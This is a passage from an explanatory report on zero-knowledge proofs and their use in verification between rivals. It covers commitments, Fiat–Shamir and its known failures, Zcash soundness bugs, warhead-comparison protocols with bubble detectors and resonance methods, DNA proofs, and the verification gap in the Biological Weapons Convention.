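One kind of polynomial commitment uses Merkle trees. In Ligero, the prover arranges its values in a matrix, treats each row as values of a polynomial, and extends the row with more values of the same polynomial. It then hashes the columns into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier asks for a random weighted sum of the rows and opens some random columns to check that they agree with the sum. If the encoding makes each row four times as long as the data, the analysis by Cascudo and colleagues implies that a matrix too corrupt to decode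 can match the prover's answer in at most five-eighths of the columns. The chance that 190 random columns all match is then about 2<sup>−129</sup>.

Another kind of commitment, called KZG after its inventors Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, uses a secret number s. Somebody picks s, publishes 2, 2<sup>s</sup>, 2<sup>s²</sup> and so on, and destroys s. (Real systems use points on an elliptic curve instead of powers of 2.) To commit to 7X + 1, the prover computes (2<sup>s</sup>)<sup>7</sup> × 2, which equals 2<sup>7s + 1</sup>, without knowing s. The commitment stays the same size however long the polynomial is. But anyone who kept s could find a different polynomial with the same value at s and open the commitment to false data.

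These systems therefore need a *trusted setup*, usually a ceremony in which many participants each mix in their own secret and then destroy it. Nobody can reconstruct s as long as at least one participant destroyed theirs.

### Looking up what is hard to calculate

Some operations that computers do quickly, such as comparing two numbers or combining their bits, take many equations. The exponentials and square roots inside neural networks take even more. A *lookup argument* replaces the calculation with a table of all valid input–output pairs, fixed in advance. The prover then shows that every pair it used is in the table. For the permit rule, the table could list the numbers from 0 to 7.

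Suppose the computation looks up 3, 5 and 3 in that table. The prover also records how often it used each entry, here twice for 3 and once for 5. The products (X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 3) and (X − 3)²(X − 5) are the same polynomial, which the parties can check at a random X. If the prover had looked up 50, the first product would be zero at X = 50, and no counts for the entries 0 to 7 could make the second product zero there. If the table holds pairs of inputs and outputs, the verifier picks a random weight that is used to combine each pair into one number.

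Xia and colleagues note that the computation required grows with both the number of lookups and the size of the table. A table for the XOR of two 32-bit numbers would need 2<sup>64</sup> rows, so provers split the numbers into bytes, which need a table of only 65,536 rows.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

So far the verifier has had to be present to choose the challenges. The *Fiat–Shamir transform*, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, removes this requirement. As *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) describes it, the prover computes each challenge itself by hashing everything the verifier would have seen up to that point.

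In the freezer example, the prover would hash the description of g, the claimed total 9 and the message 7X + 1, and use the result modulo 97 as the first challenge. To get the second challenge, it would hash all of this together with its second message. It would then send both messages at once, and anyone could recompute the hashes and run the verifier's checks.

This works because the prover must settle on a message before it can learn the challenge, and changing the message changes the hash that determines the challenge. The method of forging a colouring transcript no longer works, because the forger would need boxes whose hash happens to select the edge it prepared for. A copy of the proof is therefore evidence for anybody, and an inspector can pass it to thirty governments. The transform also prevents verifiers from choosing challenges dishonestly, so the original protocol only needs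 to be zero-knowledge with honest verifiers.

The price is that a cheating prover can retry in private. In a live protocol it gets one attempt, but with Fiat–Shamir it can vary its first message until the hash gives a lucky challenge. In the freezer example this would take only about a hundred tries. For Longfellow, Cascudo and colleagues bound the success of a cheat who computes T hashes by

T × ε + 4.5 × T²/2<sup>κ</sup>

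where ε is the largest chance of a lucky challenge in any one round and κ is the length of the hash in bits. With ε = 2<sup>−128</sup>, κ = 256 and T = 2<sup>80</sup>, this is about 2<sup>−48</sup>. Designers can lower it by *grinding*, which attaches a small computational puzzle to each message. An honest prover solves one puzzle per round, while a cheat has to solve one per attempt.

### Choosing among the main families

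Xia and colleagues point out that designers can choose the interactive protocol and the commitment scheme largely independently, so the families in this table overlap. The sizes are typical values and vary with the computation and the security level.

| Family | Setup ceremony | Proof size | Soundness assumes | If large quantum computers arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | A new one for every set of equations | 130 to 200 bytes | Hard problems on elliptic curves, plus strong limits on how an attacker can compute | Forgery becomes possible |
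| Plonk-style, with KZG | One for all computations up to a certain size | Under or around a kilobyte | Hard problems on elliptic curves and a hash that acts like a random function | Forgery becomes possible |
| Sumcheck-based | Depends on the commitment | Kilobytes to megabytes | A hash that acts like a random function, plus whatever the commitment needs | Depends on the commitment |
| STARKs | None | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes | A hash that acts like a random function | Probably still sound |

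Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, has the shortest proofs. It needs no Fiat–Shamir transform because secret values from the ceremony replace the verifier's challenges. But the parties have to hold a new ceremony whenever they change the rule they want to check. Plonk-style systems avoid this because their ceremony does not depend on the equations. Sumcheck-based systems suit computations with many regular layers, and most provers for large neural networks use them.

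A *STARK*, or "scalable transparent argument of knowledge", represents a computation as a table with one row per step and equations that link each row to the next. "Transparent" means that the setup involves no secret that somebody could keep. STARKs commit to their data with hashes, which no known quantum algorithm breaks outright. To keep proofs short, some hash-based systems check fewer positions than published theorems require and rely on conjectures about error-correcting codes. Cascudo and colleagues report that recent unpublished results contradict some of these conjectures. Longfellow does not depend on the conjectures.

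The proof family that best resists future forgery does not give the strongest secrecy. Groth16's zero knowledge is statistical, so it holds even against unlimited computing power. Cascudo and colleagues explain that the usual argument for zero knowledge in proofs that use Fiat–Shamir fails against such power. These proofs can still have *witness indistinguishability*, which means that proofs from two different valid witnesses look alike, but this protects nothing if only one witness exists.

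### Proving ordinary programs and other proofs

Writing equations by hand for every new program is slow and easily leads to mistakes. A *zkVM*, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, runs an ordinary program and outputs a proof that it ran correctly. Its designers write the equations once, for a simple processor. The equations require that each step fetches the right instruction, changes the right registers and reads from memory whatever the program last wrote there. The prover then only needs a normal program, often written in Rust. This takes more computation than equations written for one task, but a reviewer can read the program itself. The verifier receives a hash that identifies the compiled program and has to confirm that the hash matches the source code, for instance by recompiling it.

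Checking a proof is also a computation, so a prover can prove that it has checked another proof. Such *recursive* proofs make very long computations manageable. A prover could split a run into 1,024 segments, prove them on separate machines and merge the proofs in pairs, leaving a single proof after ten rounds. Each merged proof shows that the prover knows valid proofs for two neighbouring segments, and that the second segment starts in the state where the first one ended. Proving only that such proofs exist would not be enough, because short arguments also have proofs of false claims that pass the check, although nobody should be able to find them. As a last step, some systems wrap a large STARK in a Groth16 proof. The final proof is tiny, but it again requires the ceremony and is vulnerable to quantum computers.

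The name "zkVM" does not guarantee that a system will keep a party's secrets hidden. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge. Such proofs show that a computation was correct, which may be all a blockchain needs, but they can leak parts of the witness.

### How false proofs have got through

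Most of the publicly documented flaws in these systems come from cryptocurrencies, because the money involved gives attackers and researchers strong reasons to look for them. Zcash, which uses zk-SNARKs to hide payments, has had two serious flaws.

Electric Coin Company (2019), which developed Zcash, disclosed the earlier flaw eleven months after its cryptographer Ariel Gabizon found it. The published setup procedure computed some values that no honest prover needed. A cheat with these values could turn a proof of one statement into an acceptable proof of a false one, and so create money. The software that users downloaded left the values out, but they were in the public transcript of the setup ceremony. The flaw would have existed even if every participant had destroyed their secret as promised.

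The construction had no security proof of its own and relied mainly on the proof for a similar scheme. A reviewer had found a different mistake in the same paper in 2015, and the company's own attempt at a proof missed this flaw. After the discovery, four people kept the flaw secret. They removed the transcript and used a cover story to explain its removal. In October 2018, an upgrade moved Zcash to Groth16.

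The later flaw was a missing equation. In the permit example, leaving out b<sub>2</sub>(b<sub>2</sub> − 1) = 0 would let a laboratory with 50 vials pass by choosing 0, 1 and 12, because 2 + 48 = 50. Honest provers would not notice the omission, since their proofs would still be accepted. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security flaws in SNARKs, found that missing or weak equations were the most common kind of vulnerability in the circuits it covered.

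*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes such a gap in Orchard, a part of Zcash that opened in May 2022. Taylor Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, an AI model released the day before. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) traces the gap to one missing constraint that should have forced two values to be equal. Hornby's attack created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. Developers closed the gap, which had been open for four years, within days.

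Nobody can tell from Orchard's proofs whether someone used the flaw earlier, because the system hides the details of every payment. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely, since few people had the skill to find it, but they say users should not have to rely on that judgement. They propose moving all coins to a new pool and counting them as they leave the old one. Electric Coin Company had also watched the total in the affected pool, because a pool that pays out more than it took in must have contained counterfeits. Both checks count coins outside the zero-knowledge proofs, so a verifier who had only the proofs could not use them.

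Faulty Fiat–Shamir code has caused another group of failures. If the hash leaves out part of the public statement, a cheating prover can compute the challenges first and then pick a statement that fits them. In 2022 Trail of Bits disclosed errors of this type in several implementations and called them "Frozen Heart". *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, describes a real verifier that could be broken because it computed its final challenge incorrectly, although its other challenges were correct. The safe rule is to hash the full statement and all earlier messages before each challenge. The system in *VRMaaS* (2026), which proves the scores of an AI model that rates other models' answers, does this. It also ties each proof to one request and one verifier by hashing their identifiers.

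zkVMs reduce the number of equations people write by hand, but their own equations are complicated. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, tested six of them automatically. Their tool runs pairs of equivalent programs whose correct result it knows, and deliberately introduces faults during execution to see whether the zkVM still produces an acceptable proof. They found eleven bugs in three of the six systems. One of these earned a bounty of $50,000, although auditors had already examined that system.

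### A program that predicts its own challenges

Careful engineers could have avoided all these failures, but a 2025 attack works even against a correct implementation. The security analysis of Fiat–Shamir uses the random oracle model, which treats the hash as a random function, but a real hash is a short public program. *How to Prove False Statements*, by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, uses this gap to attack a standard protocol based on GKR. For any hash function, the paper shows how to construct a computation for which the verifier accepts a false result.

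Arnon and Yogev explain the idea with a toy protocol. The prover commits to a program and a secret input, and the verifier then sends a random challenge. The verifier accepts if the program outputs either the claimed result or the challenge. In a live exchange the second condition is harmless, because the prover must fix its program before it sees the challenge. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, the challenge is a hash of public data, so the prover can write a program that computes this hash and outputs it. Real GKR has no such condition, but a program that can predict the random point of a check can arrange for its errors to cancel at that point.

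Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for every program there is another that behaves identically on all inputs but lets its author prove a false output. Testing a program's behavior therefore cannot rule out the attack.

Cryptographers disagree about how alarming this is. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting as theory but expects no practical attacks, since the vulnerable cases are still highly contrived. *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), on A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, puts more weight on the general problem that idealised models can lead people to trust schemes that are insecure in practice. Schneier's argument is reassuring when neither side had reason to sabotage the program, but less so between rivals, where one side may write the program and has a strong reason to contrive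 a vulnerable one.

Several repairs exist, but none is complete. Khovratovich and colleagues suggested allowing only computations too simple to evaluate the hash. Arnon and Yogev consider this highly impractical for general systems, which must prove large computations and use simple, fast hashes. The restriction also conflicts with recursion, since a program that checks a Fiat–Shamir proof has to compute the hash. Arnon and Yogev propose that the prover solve a puzzle before each challenge. The puzzle takes longer to solve than the proved computation takes to run, so the computation cannot predict the challenge, but the verifier can check the solution quickly. They prove this secure for three-message protocols in an idealised model and leave longer protocols, such as GKR, for later work.

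Longfellow can use both remedies because it proves one specific kind of computation. Its hash is more complex than that computation, and it adds a puzzle like Arnon and Yogev's. Cascudo and colleagues judge these measures adequate. Their review is less independent than its title suggests, because Yogev is one of the four reviewers and the other three work at Ligero Inc., which shares its name with the proof system inside Longfellow.

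Mathematical proofs of security have also improved, but each covers only part of the problem. *On the Fiat-Shamir Security of FIOP-based Succinct Arguments* (2025) shows that Plonk with KZG commitments remains sound after the Fiat–Shamir transform, but it assumes a random hash. *Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs* (Ganesh and Weiss, 2026) removes that assumption for a broad class of protocols, provided that they use commitments with special properties. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a soundness argument for one GKR system and verifies its central steps by computer, but it does not cover the Fiat–Shamir transform.

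### What rivals would have to agree on

Before two rivals accept each other's proofs, they must agree on the exact equations as well as the rule in words. One missing equation can make the rule meaningless, and after the 2025 result each side also has reason to worry about who wrote the program. They could write it jointly and compile it separately to confirm that both get the same file. They also need to agree on the proof system, the field, the hash function and the inputs to each hash.

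If the system needs a setup ceremony, both sides should take part. Each side then only has to trust that it destroyed its own secret, whatever the other side did. A transparent system needs no ceremony, but its proofs are larger.

The parties can use different software. Soundness depends on the equations, the setup and the verifier's program, so each side can write its own verifier from a common specification and test it on deliberately false proofs. The prover can use any software that produces valid proofs, but the secrecy of its witness depends on that software. It should not run a rival's code without examining it, because the code could hide pieces of the witness in the proof's random-looking numbers.

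The parties may find it hardest to agree on what happens when somebody finds a flaw. For almost eight months in 2018, four people knew how to forge Zcash proofs, and by their account they used the time to repair the system. A government or company that found a flaw in a proof system it shared with a rival could keep it secret and forge proofs. An agreement could require each side to keep its witnesses, so that it can prove old claims again with repaired software. It could also require two proofs of every important claim, from unrelated proof systems. Separate teams should then write the equations for the two proofs, because the same missing equation would defeat both.

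## Tying a proof to the physical world

A zero-knowledge proof shows that committed data satisfy a relation, but not that the data are true. A laboratory with 50 vials in its freezer can claim to hold fewer than eight by committing to the number 5 and giving a valid proof about that commitment. It can do this even if it and its rival have agreed on flawless equations and tested each other's verifiers.

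### Where the committed value comes from

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, calls this the "source-integrity gap". The paper describes a system in which one AI agent proves to another that a customer's order is within a limit of $10 million, without revealing the amount. The proof is 608 bytes long and takes a few milliseconds of computing. Gopalakrishna attacked the system with altered proofs, replayed proofs and unauthorised rules, and it rejected them all. But if the database records an order of $12.5 million and the agent commits to $7.35 million, the proof is still valid and the system accepts it.

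The simplest remedy is to run the prover next to the database and have the database sign the commitment. Gopalakrishna also proposes running the prover in a trusted execution environment, for verifiers who want evidence of which program read the value. This is a protected area of a chip that runs code in isolation and signs a report of what it ran. The report includes a hash of the commitment, and the proof's challenges depend on a hash of the report, so a cheater cannot combine a genuine report with a proof about some other value.

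So far, Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a mock signing authority whose key anyone can derive. The test shows that the steps work together, but not that they are secure. Even on real hardware, the report would identify the program but not its input data. The program would therefore need its own encrypted connection to the database, so that the computer's operator could block the data but not change them.

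This may be enough for an order, because the broker will execute whatever the database contains. But a freezer inventory can be wrong about what is in the freezer, and an exact copy would repeat the error.

### Anchors

Proofs about physical things need an *anchor*, which is independent evidence that ties committed data to events in the world. One kind is a sensor that signs its readings. Los Alamos National Laboratory suggests this for checking that a uranium enrichment plant makes fuel for power stations. The operator would use the signed readings as part of the witness for a zk-SNARK, which would show regulators that the readings match the declared enrichment level without revealing the readings. The regulators would still have to trust that the sensor was on the right pipe and properly calibrated, and that nobody had extracted its signing key.

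Sealing the sensor in a tamper-evident case helps protect its key and calibration, but does not stop an operator from sending some of the uranium through a different pipe.

Random physical sampling is another kind of anchor. After the laboratory has committed to its inventory, an inspector picks some vials at random and compares them with their records. If 5 per cent of the records are false, 59 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If only one record in a thousand is false, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread falsification, but it can easily miss a single important vial.

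Inspectors can also measure the object themselves. This method relies least on the other side's records, but it may reveal exactly what that side wants to hide. Biology laboratories and data centres will need their own ways to tie proofs to the physical world, but researchers have studied this conflict most fully for nuclear warheads.

### A warhead nobody may look at

Past arms agreements between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could track by counting silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage, or required states to dismantle them, would need a way to tell a real warhead from a fake. Otherwise a state could dismantle dummies and keep the weapons. But a warhead's design is secret, and a detailed radiation measurement would reveal it.

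The traditional solution is an *information barrier*, a closed measuring device that analyses the secret data and shows only a green or a red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain why it is hard to build one that both sides accept. The *host*, the state that owns the warhead and acts as the prover, must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector, who acts as the verifier, must be sure that it measures what it is supposed to. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, note that people working on such projects usually conclude that the host would supply the device. The inspector would then have to trust a green light shown by the opponent's own equipment.

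The two sides also have to decide what to measure. They could agree on a few attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but the host would then know which fakes would pass. Or they could compare each warhead with a *template*, a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This is harder to fool, but it requires a much more detailed measurement.

### Cancelling the picture

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published in *Nature* a way to compare two warheads without recording a secret picture of either one. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* had described the method in detail the year before. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and hits an array of detectors behind it. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture similar to an X-ray. To prevent this,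 the host adds the negative of the expected picture to the detectors beforehand.

Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the tube records the neutron total from several exposures without electronics.

The inspection then works as follows:

1. The parties agree on a number of bubbles, N<sub>max</sub>, equal to what a detector would record with nothing in the beam. Say it is 1,000.
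2. The inspector names the orientation of the warhead and the detector positions to be measured.
3. The host, who knows the design, works out the expected counts. If the host expects 400 bubbles behind a dense part, it secretly exposes that detector to neutrons until it holds about 600. A detector behind a thin part, where the host expects 850, gets about 150.
4. The host offers two preloaded detectors for each position, in opaque covers. The inspector decides which goes behind the template and which behind the test object.
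5. The parties expose both objects to the beam and count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector holds about 1,000.

The inspector learns nothing from a reading of 1,000 because that number was agreed in advance. The simulator argument applies here too, since the inspector could have produced the same results without a warhead.

The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. A neutron count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in a detector, only the other 400 would vary, typically by about 20. After enough repetitions, the inspector could work out the 400 from the size of the variation. The host therefore uses neutrons to create the preload as well, so that it varies randomly around 600. The variances, 600 and 400 in this example, then add up to 1,000 whatever the warhead contains.

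The 2012 design used random preloads instead. The host would give two detector arrays the same random starting values, and the inspector could compare the arrays after the measurements without reading either picture. Since those preloads contained no warhead secrets, the inspector could open nine pairs out of ten to check that the host had prepared them honestly. But the design required a hypothetical detector that returned to zero after reaching a set value. The later preloads work with existing bubble detectors but are as secret as the warhead, so the inspector needs another way to detect false ones.

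### Why the inspector chooses last

Suppose the host offers a fake that lets through 500 neutrons where the real warhead, used as the template, lets through 400. The host can hide the difference by preparing a detector with 600 bubbles for the template and another with 500 for the fake, so that both end with 1,000 bubbles. But the inspector decides which detector is used on which object. If the inspector swaps them, the template's detector ends with 900 bubbles and the fake's with 1,100. Both differ from 1,000 by about three times the normal variation.

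The host must prepare the detectors before learning the inspector's choice, just as the prover in the colouring protocol must fill the boxes before learning which edge the verifier will choose. If the measurement reliably detects every mismatch, the cheat goes undetected through one round with probability 1/2 and through five rounds with probability 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

With more warheads, the parties need fewer repetitions. Philippe and colleagues consider 25 objects and one template. If the host hides one fake and prepares one matching false preload, the inspector assigns that preload to the fake with probability 1/26, so the inspector catches the host about 96 per cent of the time.

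Real measurements also miss some mismatches. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculate the host's best chance of cheating undetected when there are ten objects, including one genuine template, and the measurement misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time. The host can offer nine fakes with nine false preloads. With probability 1/10, the inspector pairs the only honest preload with the template, and everything matches. Otherwise, the host still has a 10 per cent chance of going undetected, so its total chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Hiding one fake gives the same chance, but five fakes would be much easier to detect because there are 252 ways to place five false preloads among ten objects.

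An inspector can lower this chance by repeating the test. Repeating it also catches a host who prepares preloads halfway between those for the real warhead and the fake, hoping that both mismatches will be small enough to pass. A host who is caught also gives away secrets, because the mismatch reveals something about the preload.

### Simulated fakes

In 2012, Glaser and colleagues simulated inspections of a simplified plutonium core and three fakes: one missing 800 grams of plutonium, one made of lead, and one made of plutonium dioxide containing the same mass of plutonium. The simulated inspections distinguished all three fakes from the original.

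In 2013, Glaser and colleagues simulated the bubble-detector version with the British Test Object, an unclassified set of nested shells containing 7.75 kilograms of tungsten. They simulated 367 detectors with N<sub>max</sub> = 1,000 and created a fake by replacing the tungsten with lead of the same shape. The inspector's test added up the squared differences between the counts and 1,000. With the threshold set to reject 5 per cent of genuine objects, 60 to 65 detectors were enough for the test to miss the fake less than 1 per cent of the time. The inspector would retest every rejected object to clear the genuine ones.

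In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) simulated a less obvious change by removing 543 grams of tungsten from one segment of the outer ring. This is 7 per cent of the tungsten, and most of the picture stays the same. They also simulated a change in material but not shape by lowering the share of plutonium-239 in a plutonium sphere from 93.7 to 81.2 per cent. For this they used much slower neutrons, because fast neutrons cause fission at similar rates in materials that can sustain a chain reaction and in related materials that cannot.

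### An experiment with metal cubes

The 2016 experiment at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory used real neutrons but no nuclear material. Philippe and colleagues built a reference object from two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel and hid it under an aluminium hood. They placed seven preloaded bubble detectors behind the object and exposed it to neutrons for about four minutes at a time. Each result combined ten exposures, which gave an N<sub>max</sub> of 1,191 bubbles.

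They repeated the measurement with four fakes. The p-value in the table is the probability that a genuine object would produce counts at least this far from the agreed number.

| Object tested | p-value |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.474 |
| Pattern swapped left to right | Below 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube added | Below 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
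| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The first three fakes were unmistakable. The last would fail a test that rejects 5 per cent of genuine objects but pass one that rejects 1 per cent. Philippe and colleagues recommend stricter criteria or more measurements when the differences are this small. More bubbles would help because the difference grows in proportion to the number of bubbles, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

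The experiment also revealed a less obvious secrecy problem. The host's measurement of the reference object contains random errors. If the host uses that measurement to prepare many preloads, the same errors appear in all of them, and an inspector who averages the results of many inspections could find a pattern. The host therefore has to measure the reference very precisely before the first inspection.

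Tests on the cubes showed that the cancellation works in one orientation and at one beam energy. Princeton University (2016) listed open questions, including how to obtain a warhead and confirm that it is real, and whether firing neutrons at it would be safe.

### Recognising isotopes

Researchers at MIT developed a different method that is directly sensitive to isotopes. This matters because a fake could have the right shape and element but the wrong isotope. A nucleus absorbs photons of specific energies, then re-emits photons. Each isotope has its own set of energies, typically far enough apart (more than 10,000 electronvolts) for a detector to separate them.

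*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes a possible inspection in which a beam of photons with many energies passes through the warhead. Each isotope in the warhead removes some of the photons at its own energies. The remaining beam hits a foil, which absorbs photons at the same energies and emits them again towards a detector. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the lower that isotope's peak in the detector's reading.

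The foil hides the warhead's composition because the height of each peak depends on the compositions of both the warhead and the foil, and the host keeps the foil's secret. Suppose a peak contains 300 counts. The foil might produce 600 counts on its own and the warhead remove half, or the foil might produce 1,200 and the warhead remove three-quarters. The inspector cannot tell which, but can measure the template and the test object with the same foil and compare the peaks. The foil must stay in place between the two measurements, because a host who could change it could make a fake's peaks match the template's.

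The inspector sees only a number agreed in advance when using bubble detectors, but sees the actual peaks in the foil method, where secrecy depends on the foil. If the objects differ, the ratio of their peaks also shows how much more of the beam one of them removed.

*Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) reports simulations in which a related method detected fakes without revealing the isotopes or the geometry. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) reports an experiment showing that a version with neutrons was feasible.

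Any method that compares warheads with a template requires someone to show first that the template is real. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes R. Scott Kemp, the lead author of an earlier paper on a physical cryptographic method, calling that method "the first unspoofable warhead verification system for disarmament treaties", which is too strong a claim for any method that relies on a template.

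### Is the template real?

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the Princeton proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They point out that a successful inspection shows only that the objects are alike, so all of them could be empty containers.

Glaser and colleagues propose that inspectors choose the template at random from a deployment site, where a state has a strong reason to keep real weapons. Princeton University describes an alternative that needs no single template. Inspectors compare a large set of warheads, including some they pick from deployed missiles. If all the warheads match and at least one is real, all are real.

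These are good answers, but they rely on a judgement about military behaviour and on an unbroken chain of custody from the missile to the measuring room. The Sandia reviewers saw no way to do without an authenticated template, and noted that it must be available at every later inspection, so the parties may have to guard it for years.

Even a genuine template doesn't help inspectors find warheads the host has not declared, so a state could pass every inspection honestly and still keep an extra warhead in a tunnel. Glaser and Goldston call this problem very important but leave it outside their protocol.

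### When a mismatch reveals the secret

The bubble method hides the design only if the warhead's picture cancels the preload, which is the negative of that picture. If the beam fails to switch on, the detectors show the entire preload. If the warhead is slightly misplaced, too many bubbles form on one side of each internal edge and too few on the other. Marleau and colleagues add that an error too small to notice in one inspection could reveal the design if it recurred in many.

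This also makes the equipment difficult to test. Inspectors will want to see it reject a fake, but a rejection exposes part of the preload.

One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector can still see that some counts are too high or too low, but not where they occurred. The squared-difference test in the 2013 simulation does not use the positions, so it would still work. The Sandia reviewers consider this promising, but say that nobody has yet shown whether the spread of the counts alone could reveal information.

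Glaser and Goldston also propose a form of commitment. Someone photographs the detectors without developing the film, and the host then examines the detectors in private. If the host finds an accidental leak, it can withhold them. Otherwise, it releases them, and the inspector develops the film to check that the host has not changed the counts.

But a host whose fake has just failed the test could also withhold the result and blame a misaligned beam. The commitment prevents the host from changing a bad result, but not from hiding it. The treaty would have to specify how many results a host may withhold and require a new test, with a new random choice, after each one.

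### Who trusts the detectors?

Bubble detectors contain no electronics that the host could rig with a hidden switch or the inspector could use to spy. But the host could still supply detectors that always show 1,000 bubbles. Under the protocol of Philippe and colleagues, the inspector therefore chooses which of the host's detectors to use and takes others home to test. After an inspection, the inspector can also have some of the used detectors pressurized to remove the bubbles, then expose them again. Each side measures the neutron beam with its own instruments to confirm that the beam ran for the agreed time.

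The method still requires some trust in equipment. The 2016 experiment used a camera and commercial software to count the bubbles, although the researchers compared the results with counts made by eye from large prints. The method also requires that the inspector cannot tell preloaded bubbles from new ones, for example by their age, and cannot measure the faint radioactivity that neutrons leave in the tubes.

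Philippe, Barak and Glaser describe another option, in which the inspector supplies an electronic information barrier that the parties use only once. The host runs the inspection, commits to the result and keeps the device, taking it apart if necessary to look for hidden functions. The host reveals the result only after this. This reverses the usual arrangement and lets the host, whose secrets are at risk, examine the device last. The method still needs care, because even a device that outputs only "pass" or "fail" could send a secret message through a sequence of false results.

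The equipment also limits how often the parties can repeat a test. A computer can run 1,000 rounds of a digital proof, but Marleau and colleagues estimate that each warhead measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. They doubt that inspectors could make many more than a few tens of measurements per object. They add that the two governments would probably want to convince other countries too, but the record of an interactive proof cannot convince them.

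A more recent proposal, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023), moves part of the work into software. It combines neural networks with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting them. The method aims to detect changes in both the materials and the internal structure of a warhead. Encryption can protect a measurement after it is made, but if an electronic detector produces the data, both sides again have to trust that detector. According to the paper, decades of research have not yet produced a fully worked-out optimal protocol.

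### Proving that two samples differ

The bubble method keeps the objects secret only when they match, so it would not help someone who wants to prove that their DNA does not match a sample from a crime scene. *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (2014), by Ben Fisch, Daniel Freund and Moni Naor, includes a protocol for showing that two DNA samples differ without revealing the person's profile.

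A forensic DNA profile is a list of numbers, so a suspect could commit to a profile and prove digitally that it differs from the one found at the scene. This would not prove that the profile is the suspect's own, because the suspect could commit to somebody else's numbers. The protocol therefore has to start with the biological sample, which makes the laboratory procedure part of the proof.

As Philippe and colleagues explain, Fisch, Freund and Naor divide a protocol with physical operations into a logical layer and a physical layer. In the logical layer, they replace each physical operation with an ideal one that does exactly what it should and reveals nothing else. They can then prove soundness and zero knowledge mathematically, as they would for a digital protocol. The physical layer contains the assumptions that connect this proof to the real world, for example that a DNA test reads the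 right parts of the DNA and leaves no other usable trace. If the real procedure satisfies these assumptions, the guarantees also hold for it.

With this separation, each side can see which physical facts it has to check. A cryptographer can examine the logical layer, while a forensic scientist tests whether a used tube still contains enough DNA to recover the profile. If it does, the police could learn the suspect's profile from the tube even if the mathematics is sound. The police need evidence that the sample came from the suspect, so an officer would have to watch the suspect give the sample and keep it in sight until the test begins.

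## Claims that biology laboratories could prove

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the main international treaty against biological weapons, entered into force in 1975 and still has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly because it thought inspections would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Revill (2024) writes in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* that this failure has hampered discussion of verification since.

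The treaty's members are discussing verification again. They set up a working group in December 2022 to look at transparency, compliance and verification, among other things, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's brief *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Revill describes three days of constructive talks a year later. He notes that governments now have methods they lacked around 2000, such as microbial forensics, which uses biological traces to work out where a microbe came from. But he sees a gap between what is technically possible and what member states think. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) warns that the treaty faces unprecedented challenges now that AI and new biotechnologies have transformed the field.

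*Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience R&D* (2025), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argues that more openness about research would make secret weapons programmes costlier to run and easier to detect. Cryptography could help only if it is possible to gain some assurance against such programmes without that openness.

### Why laboratories keep their records closed

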